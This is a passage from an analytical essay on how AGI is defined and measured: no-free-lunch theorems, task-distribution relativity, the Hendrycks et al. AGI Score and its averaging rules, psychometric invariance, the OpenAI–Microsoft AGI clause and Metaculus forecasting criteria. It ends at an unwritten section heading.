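The *no-free-lunch theorems* of the 1990s seem to pose a further problem for any general measure. David Wolpert proved one of the best known, which shows that if every way of sorting items into two classes is equally likely, every learning method averages 50% correct on items it has not seen. Suppose a program has learned which of nine pictures show cats and must now judge a tenth. The tenth is a cat in half of the labellings that fit the first nine, so whatever the program answers, it is right in half of the cases. A similar theorem covers searching for the highest value of a function. If all functions are equally likely, a program that moves towards higher values finds the peak no sooner on average than one that moves towards lower values.

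These theorems average over all conceivable problems equally, and nearly all of those are noise, with nothing to learn, so the theorems do not rule out broad ability. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that at most about two in a million random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas real data sets compress well. They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure. This suggests that quite different real problems have enough in common for one method to do well on many of them.

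The theorems show that no method is better than another until someone says which problems are likely. The formula avoids the 50% result by weighting simple environments more heavily. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) takes the same approach to learning from labelled examples, replacing the equal weights with a preference for simplicity. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved that some search methods beat others under such a weighting. The advantage is small, because under weak assumptions no computable method finds the peak much faster than random search. They note that this weighting, too, depends on the reference machine.

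### An agent, a task distribution and a budget

If someone has to choose the weights, a definition can at least state them. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint by a single author, treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things. He writes it as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent and μ now stands for the weights on tasks:

- T, the *task family*, is the set of tasks that may come up.
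- μ, the *task distribution*, is how likely each of them is.
- Π, the *performance measure*, is how evaluators score the agent on a task.
- B, the *resource budget*, limits computing power, memory, time, attempts and the use of tools.

An agent has to meet nine conditions relative to these. For example, it must succeed on most tasks, adapt quickly to new ones and benefit from earlier experience. Someone must set a separate threshold for most of the conditions.

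The universal formula fits this scheme except that Legg and Hutter deliberately left out a budget. Its task family is all computable environments, its distribution comes from the reference machine, and its performance measure is expected reward. They argue that nobody would call a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a person more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Majumdar holds that a claim of generality means little without a budget, since more computing power can change the result. Definitions based on learning efficiency also limit one resource, experience. The budget matters in practice too. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark with harnesses that managed its memory differently.

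Majumdar proves that the same agent can be AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. The same argument would show that whether someone is a good cook depends on which dishes are counted, so we learn little about AGI in particular from the theorem. Knowing how far the weights have to move before a verdict changes is more useful.

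Suppose an agent needs an average score of 0.90 to qualify and gets 0.92. If someone moves 5% of the weight to tasks that the agent always fails and scales down the rest evenly, the average falls to 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, and the agent no longer qualifies. Moving only 1% would leave the average at 0.911, and the agent would still qualify. It stops qualifying once the shift exceeds about 2.2%, or about 9% for an agent that starts with an average of 0.99.

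Majumdar overstates his result when he writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can overturn a verdict. His proof covers only shifts larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows an agent to fail 10% of tasks, more than 10% of the weight has to move to guarantee a different verdict for every agent. A smaller shift is enough only for an agent that is already close to the limit.

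Demanding a pass under every possible distribution doesn't help either. A distribution could put all its weight on the agent's worst task, so the agent would have to pass every task, which is close to Toby Walsh's demand that Astra match all human cognitive capabilities. As a compromise, Majumdar allows the claim to cover a stated range of distributions. If that range included every distribution within five percentage points of an agreed one, the agent at 0.92 would fail and the one at 0.99 would pass. His conclusion that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" applies only to predictions that name neither a distribution nor a range.

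### Whether anyone could certify it

Majumdar also argues that even when all of this is specified, no computable procedure can certify that an agent is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the word "hello". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can always decide correctly, given the code of an arbitrary program, whether that program has it. This is because some programs may run for ever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop.

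The theorem probably does not apply here, because Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, a checker could run the agent on each task and stop it when the time was up. This might take an extremely long time, but it would end. His proof treats a run that exceeds its limits as one that never finishes, although the checker could count it as a failure. The question is harder for an infinite family of tasks, and he would need a more careful argument than the one he gives.

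Even if the theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible program. Evaluators usually want to know about one system, and they can accept a small risk of error. If they draw 1,000 tasks at random from the agreed distribution and the agent passes 920, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. This gives them good evidence that its true pass rate is above 90%, without reading its code. The same reasoning weakens Majumdar's claim that an AI system could not improve itself by checking whether its successors are AGI. The system could also test them on samples and accept that it would sometimes be wrong.

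Such evidence holds only for the distribution the evaluators sampled. If they had moved 5% of its weight to tasks the agent always fails before drawing their 1,000 tasks, the agent would have passed about 874.

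## Scoring AI with tests of human cognition

Majumdar's scheme still needs someone to choose and weight the tasks. Psychologists have been choosing tasks to test the human mind for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows their choices. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the psychometrician Kevin McGrew and Gary Marcus, whom Forrester's analysts accused of setting this definition aside.

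"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A system that can do all the tasks under all ten gets an "AGI Score" of 100%, which the paper counts as AGI.

### Ten abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. People who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on general knowledge, and people who are good at rotation tend to be good at folding, but the links between the two pairs are weaker. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that would produce this pattern. Two factors would be enough here, and a researcher might name them "acquired knowledge" and "visual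 processing". Factors usually correlate with one another too, so researchers can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of such studies and arranged the abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow ones such as associative memory at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning in the middle and a single general factor, g, at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

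Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities for machines and scored two OpenAI models, with up to ten points for each ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
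| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone talked about yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
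| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework describes tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 their project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official score. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles suggest that it would do better than GPT-5 at on-the-spot reasoning, but that ability accounts for only three of the 43 points GPT-5 missed.

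GPT-5 lost ten points on long-term memory storage alone, and whether a newer system would earn them depends partly on what counts as memory. Developers can give a model a very long text to work from, or let it search a database of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing ability. They would accept a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. But the tasks can't separate this from a workaround, since a system that looks up yesterday's grocery list in its notes can still say what was on it. A grader would have to decide whether the notes are part of the system being tested, and the choice of harness raises the same problem for ARC-AGI.

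In "A Definition of AGI", the "well-educated adult" who scores 100% is a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, not simply someone with a degree. The sample questions cover topics such as the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Calculus is worth two points, so a graduate who has forgotten all of it can score at most 98%. Many well-educated adults would therefore fall short of 100%, which makes that mark a doubtful place to put human level.

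### One set of scores, several totals

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57. Someone who thinks a general intelligence need not see, hear or react quickly could drop those three abilities, which would raise the average to about 63. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. The minimum is also 0.

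An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while a minimum limits the total to the score of the weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the average, although they also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is a better argument for the minimum. They admit that the total "could be misleading". A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90% and still forget everything it had been told, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

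These rules agree at 100%, because an average, a geometric mean and a minimum can each reach 100 only if all ten scores do. Dropping abilities can change the verdict even at 100%, since a blind and deaf system could then qualify. The choice of rule matters for any lower cut-off and for any claim about how far away AGI is. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the scores to suggest that "we're already halfway to AGI". In the same essay, Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with full marks in nine abilities and half marks in memory storage would average exactly 95, but its geometric mean would be 93 and its minimum 50.

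Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths cancel out weaknesses. Instead of picking one stricter rule, he uses a whole family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how heavily low scores count. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still. For a system with just two abilities, scored 100 and 25, the three results would be 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati's final score is the average height of the curve as p runs from −1 to 1:

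AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". He applied the formula to the published scores, using a total of 58 for GPT-5 (the current total is 57).

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's 16 looks like a mistake, because GPT-5 has a zero among its scores and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To keep the formula usable, he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and a millionth of full marks gives his result. The answer depends heavily on that choice. With GPT-5's current scores, the geometric mean is 31 if zero becomes a thousandth of full marks, 15 if it becomes a millionth and 8 if it becomes a billionth. No memory test could distinguish between scores that small. Even without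 the substitution, the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If a grader gave GPT-5 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39, while the ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point.

The area is less sensitive to this substitution and would be about 22 with true zeros. It is more sensitive to the range of p. The half of the range below zero adds nothing for a system that scores 0 on at least one ability, so GPT-5 would get about 43 if p ran only from 0 to 1.

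Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. He also applied his formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67, but none of those benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next. Fourati warns that no such total can measure progress towards AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability.

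The weights within each ability are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues give four points to speech recognition and one each to planning and musical judgement. They say they weighted the ten broad abilities equally to reward breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. Even so, a developer who wanted a higher score would gain more by improving a model's speech recognition than its planning.

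### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Combining the scores better would not help if the tests measured something different in machines than in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

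They want testers to check for *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant across two groups if people with the same true level of a trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. A maths test written in English is not invariant between native speakers and newcomers, because a newcomer who is just as good at maths may lose marks on the wording. In a common model, the score X on a test item is

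X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the person's true level of the trait, λ is the item's *loading*, or how strongly the score responds to the trait, α is a baseline and ε is random noise. Researchers estimate the baselines and loadings separately for each group. If they differ, the same score can mean different levels of the trait.

Language models fail this check on personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes how Dorner and others gave a standard questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not form the five groups that people's answers do, even where they passed a common test of consistency. *GYROval* (2026) cites a much larger comparison by Meyer and others, covering 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on statements that point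 towards a trait and on statements that point away from it correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in models (0.61 to 0.81). Habits such as agreeing with everything explained 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

A careless tester could easily miss that a model is agreeing with contradictory statements. If the model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the scoring rule reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3. The model then looks like a moderately sociable person.

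These results don't carry over directly to the AGI Score, because a habit of agreeing won't produce the right answer to a maths problem. But the AGI scores contain a similar case. GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for recognising letters, where a sample question asks which letter is missing from "do_r". In a person, failing that question would reveal poor literacy, and they would hardly be able to write a clear paragraph. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failure partly to the way it processes text, in chunks called tokens that often contain several letters.

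Human tests work partly because people's abilities go together. An examiner can ask a law graduate a few hundred questions and reasonably infer much that the exam didn't cover, such as that she won't make up cases. That inference is unsafe for a language model. Sühr and colleagues warn that giving models the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. GPT-5's scores show the same gap. It earned nine points out of ten for general knowledge and none of the four available for avoiding invented facts.

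In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that AI models' scores were positively correlated for every pair of eight benchmarks. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. However, newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, models learn from overlapping data, and developers tune them to known benchmarks. Any of these could produce correlations without a shared underlying ability.

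The pattern may also not last. On four benchmarks, the single dimension explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning began to appear. Krakauer treats the change as provisional because the two groups contained only eight and four models. If the change is real, a description of abilities based on one generation of models may not apply to the next. Researchers have not had this problem with people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate positively across many populations and cultures.

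Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing narrow abilities one by one. A grader can check whether a system recalls last week's conversation without assuming that memory goes with reasoning. Most of the objection therefore no longer applies if the framework is read as a checklist of things an accomplished adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase the test questions to catch models that have trained on them.

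The theory behind a checklist of cognitive abilities has a long record with people, but that is little evidence that the list is complete for machines. Factor analysis picks out only abilities on which people differ. Every healthy adult knows that a cup still exists when someone puts it in a cupboard, so a test of this would produce no differences and no factor, although a machine might fail it. Aguilera Briones argues that a century of standardising human tests makes them reproducible but can't establish that the adapted versions measure the same property in an artificial system. He also sees an advantage in the theory's age, because its main divisions predate the argument over AGI and nobody can quietly drop one after seeing which system fails it.

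Full invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* describes a dispute over whether comparisons between cultures need it, and notes that the human survey it builds on lacks a strong form of invariance across populations. If researchers compare countries with imperfect tests, they could compare people and machines that way too, provided they know roughly how large the distortion is. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the distortion for the ten abilities yet. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both the AGI definition and the paper by Sühr and colleagues. The two positions are compatible if the AGI Score is a checklist, but not if GPT-5's 57% is meant to measure human-like intelligence.

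### Human-level, not economy-level

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They measure mental abilities that educated people commonly have, and leave out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for. They caution that the score does not directly predict automation or how quickly AI will spread through the economy.

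"A Definition of AGI" uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and it allows that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. It doesn't treat earnings as a sign of general intelligence, since the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without having any. A system could score 100% on the paper's tests and still not know how to audit a bank, while one that scores far less could take over work that needs only its strongest abilities.

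## AGI in a contract and in forecasting questions

Hendrycks and colleagues left paid work out of their definition of AGI, but OpenAI made it central. The company's charter, first published in 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were set to end when AGI arrived, so somebody had to be able to rule on whether it had. Forecasting sites have a similar problem, because a question about when AGI will arrive is of little use unless somebody can eventually close it with a date.

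### The charter's wording

OpenAI's charter does not explain the terms of its definition. "Humans" could mean the average worker in each job or the best one. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose that in a small economy 60 people earn €20,000 each as carers and cleaners, and 40 earn €60,000 each at desks. A system that outperforms all the desk workers and none of the others can do 40% of the jobs, which account for two thirds of the wages. It therefore qualifies as AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

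Wages can also change. If competition from the system cuts desk pay to €10,000, desk work shrinks to a quarter of the wage bill, and the same system fails on both counts. A system could therefore stop qualifying as AGI because it lowered the pay for the work it does. Using wages from a fixed base year would prevent this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, it may be impossible to tell whether a system outperforms people at real work until companies have deployed it, and they may hold back for legal or ethical reasons. A system that could do most jobs but is allowed to do few of them would count as AGI under a definition based on ability, but not under one based on results.

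OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", on a 2024 page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This description is closer to a cognitive definition than to an economic one.

### From a board's decision to a date

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void if OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract's definition nearly matches the charter's but refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. The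 singular would make it harder to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from another OpenAI model.

That definition did not specify a test for AGI, so the power to decide mattered more than the wording. OpenAI alone had that power, and VentureBeat reported that the company's six-member board would make the decision. According to Fortune (2025), this gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in it, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Regardless of what the systems could do, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft from a delay.

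Under a later agreement, from 2023, AGI would reportedly arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure rests on a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which Willison quotes and which was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The companies' joint announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not include it.

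Accounts also differ on how the figure fitted into the contract. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, which would make AGI harder to reach because a system would have to meet it and also outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes it as a second trigger alongside a declaration by the board, in which case Microsoft could lose rights through either one.

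Accountants can measure profit, but it depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. If five companies sold equally capable systems that could do most office work, competition might push their profits close to zero, and none of the systems would qualify. A company with a patent on a very successful drug could earn $100 billion from an AI system that only designs molecules. If systems also had to outperform people at most work, the drug-design system would not qualify either, and the office systems would still fail on profit. The reported test was the *ability* to generate the profits, so anyone applying it before the money came in would have had to rely on a sales forecast. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

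In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was better than letting an interested party decide alone, but the panel could only check a declaration, and OpenAI still chose when to make one. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies named neither the panel's members nor its criteria, and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear on a podcast that they had no shared definition. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but did not say what the definition was.

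The October terms also set a measurable limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing-power thresholds well above what developers then used to train leading models. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to ability because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of it.

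Six months later the companies dropped the AGI trigger from the main terms, as the announcements by Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI show.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |
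| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale of OpenAI's products through other clouds | API (access for developers' software) exclusive to Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Allowed for all products |

The April announcement does not mention AGI and describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". As far as Willison can tell, this means the AGI clause no longer applies. Greg Brockman later supported this reading when reporters at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

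Each revision made the terms easier to apply in one respect but moved them further from the charter's wording. A profit figure can be audited, at least afterwards, but it does not show what human work a system can do. A panel is more independent than a board, but outsiders could not have checked its verdict against a standard. The end of 2030 is easy to verify but does not depend on what AI can do. This is probably a sensible outcome for a commercial contract, because Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on who would pay whom without defining intelligence.

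Under another trigger in the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Somebody would have to forecast AGI before there was any system to test, so the forecast would need a definition at least as clear as the contract's.

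### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events and a formula combines their answers. Two of its questions, both from 2020, supply the kind of definition the contract lacked. The first is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which the site closes when a single system can do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them:

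- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages.
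- Learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has a harder list:

- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio.
- Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware.
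- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

Both questions require a unified system, so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. For the harder question, Metaculus accepts a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Developers can therefore make the declaration themselves, as OpenAI could under its contract, but it has to refer to named tests, so Brockman's remark that we are in the AGI era would not be enough.

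### Criteria that age

Both questions were still open in July 2026, although AI systems had met several of the criteria years before. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, when the 75th percentile was around 600. Language models have also scored above 90% on Winograd schemas. Specialised programs have explored Montezuma's Revenge thoroughly, but they needed billions of frames of play. The criterion limits play to 100 hours, which is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. None of the other three criteria limits how much experience a system may use.

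The MMLU criterion shows another way an old test can make a forecasting question hard to resolve. Leading models passed an average of 90% in 2024, but the question also requires 75% in every subject, which assumes that the answer key is sound throughout. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75% because its answers didn't match the key. APPS is a problem because developers have largely moved on to newer programming tests and have little reason to report a score on it.

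The conversational test is probably the biggest obstacle to resolving the weaker question. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can adapt to the machine and look for whatever it does worst. Developers also gain little from training a commercial model to pretend to be human for two hours. The car model is a further obstacle for the stronger question, as Wozniak's Coffee Test was for Astra, because software needs a body to build anything.

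Even if a system met the weaker criteria, one could still doubt that it was general. *None of these indicators actually imply …*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical company that further trains an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the video game. The system would count as unified because the same network would do all three tasks and could talk about them. But the extra training might even have made it worse at other things. The criteria are useful because people can apply them, but their author had to guess in 2020 which tasks only a fairly general system would manage, and some of those guesses have not held up.

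### Why the expected date kept moving

In a copy of the Metaculus page stored in December 2024, the community's median date for weakly general AI was 11 December 2026. In July 2025 the median was 2 May 2027, and in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 it was 11 April 2028. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028. AI systems improved a great deal over those 19 months, but the median date stayed about two years away.

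Much of the shift to a later date could have happened without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI or changing their minds at all. The December 2024 forecast put a quarter of the probability before September 2025. Once that month had passed and the question was still open, only 75% of the original probability remained, so the new median was the point where the old forecast had reached 62.5%. If probability was spread evenly between the old median and the old upper quartile, October 2029, that point falls in about May 2028. The same calculation for July 2026 gives about May 2029, some nine months later than the actual median. By this rough estimate, forecasters became slightly more optimistic, or a different mix of people took part.

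The forecast date also combines expectations about AI with expectations about testing. Someone who believes that a current model could meet all four criteria, but doubts that anyone will organise a Loebner-style test before 2028, should forecast 2028 or later.

The median forecast date for the first general AI system has moved less regularly. It was April 2030 in a copy of the Metaculus page stored in February 2025, and July 2032 that August. According to Longterm Wiki, it was September 2032 in March 2026. In July 2026 it was October 2032. Forecasters also disagree widely. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

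### What the differences between forecasts measure

Other groups have asked about different thresholds and obtained much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts predict events, asked its panel in April and May 2026 when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Aguilera Briones cites two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group.

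| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four weaker tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four harder tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
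| AI Impacts, 2023 | "High-level machine intelligence": unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Full automation of labor": machines could do the same for every occupation | 2116 |

The Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives by 2100, and its experts gave that a median chance of 80%. Someone who accepted both that figure and the Institute's median date of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Metaculus has no such condition, and forecasters there put only about 1.5% of their probability after 2199.

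The 88 years between the first and last rows of the table don't measure the effect of definitions alone, because the rows also differ in who answered, when, and how the question was put. The two Metaculus rows come closest to isolating the definition, because they have the same date and source and probably many of the same forecasters. Their forecasts are four years apart. The Institute's two rows use one definition but two kinds of respondent, the second being people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and their forecasts are three years apart. The 18-year gap between the Institute's experts and the harder Metaculus question combines differences in definition and respondents with the condition about 2100, and these numbers aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

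The AI Impacts rows, which come from one survey and are 69 years apart, are better evidence of the effect of question wording than of the effect of definitions. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation in this sense should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Slow adoption can't explain the difference either, because both questions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them.

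AI Impacts had randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. But the occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Respondents who have just thought about a surgeon's work may find full automation harder to imagine than those who consider "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be largely due to framing. It also found that researchers give later dates when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

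The 2023 survey also shows that such dates can change sharply when the definition stays fixed. A similar survey a year earlier gave medians of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. The 2023 medians were 13 and 48 years sooner, shifts larger than the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

### Whether all definitions will be met together

Some people reply that arguments about definitions are a distraction because all the serious definitions will be met at about the same time. The best reason to think so is that AI may speed up its own development. A system good enough to do research could help close its remaining gaps in memory, robotics or anything else. The first and last definitions would then be met within a year or two of each other, and in the long run their order would hardly matter.

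The gap between the AI Impacts dates seems to come mostly from how people were thinking about the question, so it does not refute this reply. The Metaculus dates are somewhat stronger evidence against it. If the same people answered both questions and believed that a system meeting the weaker criteria would meet the harder ones within a few months, the two medians should be a few months apart. They are four years apart, which suggests that many forecasters expect a longer delay, perhaps because of the robot. That delay is short compared with their uncertainty about either date, so someone who only wants to know whether AGI is more likely in the 2030s or the 2080s can reasonably ignore it.

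All of these are still forecasts, and events so far fit the reply less well. In 2023, DeepMind's researchers considered their lowest level of AGI already reached. Three years later, there was still no agreement that any system had reached AGI by the stricter definitions. Defenders of the reply can answer that "Emerging AGI" was never a serious threshold, or that the acceleration has only just begun. If they give the first answer, they need to say in advance which definitions are serious. Otherwise they could drop any definition that was met later than the others, and no evidence could show the reply to be wrong.

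The choice of criteria could also have changed how long Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's research methods. Under the October 2025 terms, that access was to end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had used something like the weaker Metaculus criteria and verified AGI on the median forecast date of August 2028, Microsoft would have lost access more than two years early. Under the harder criteria, with a median forecast of October 2032, access would have lasted until the end of 2030.

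## Coding agents and paid work: economic effect without a cognitive verdict

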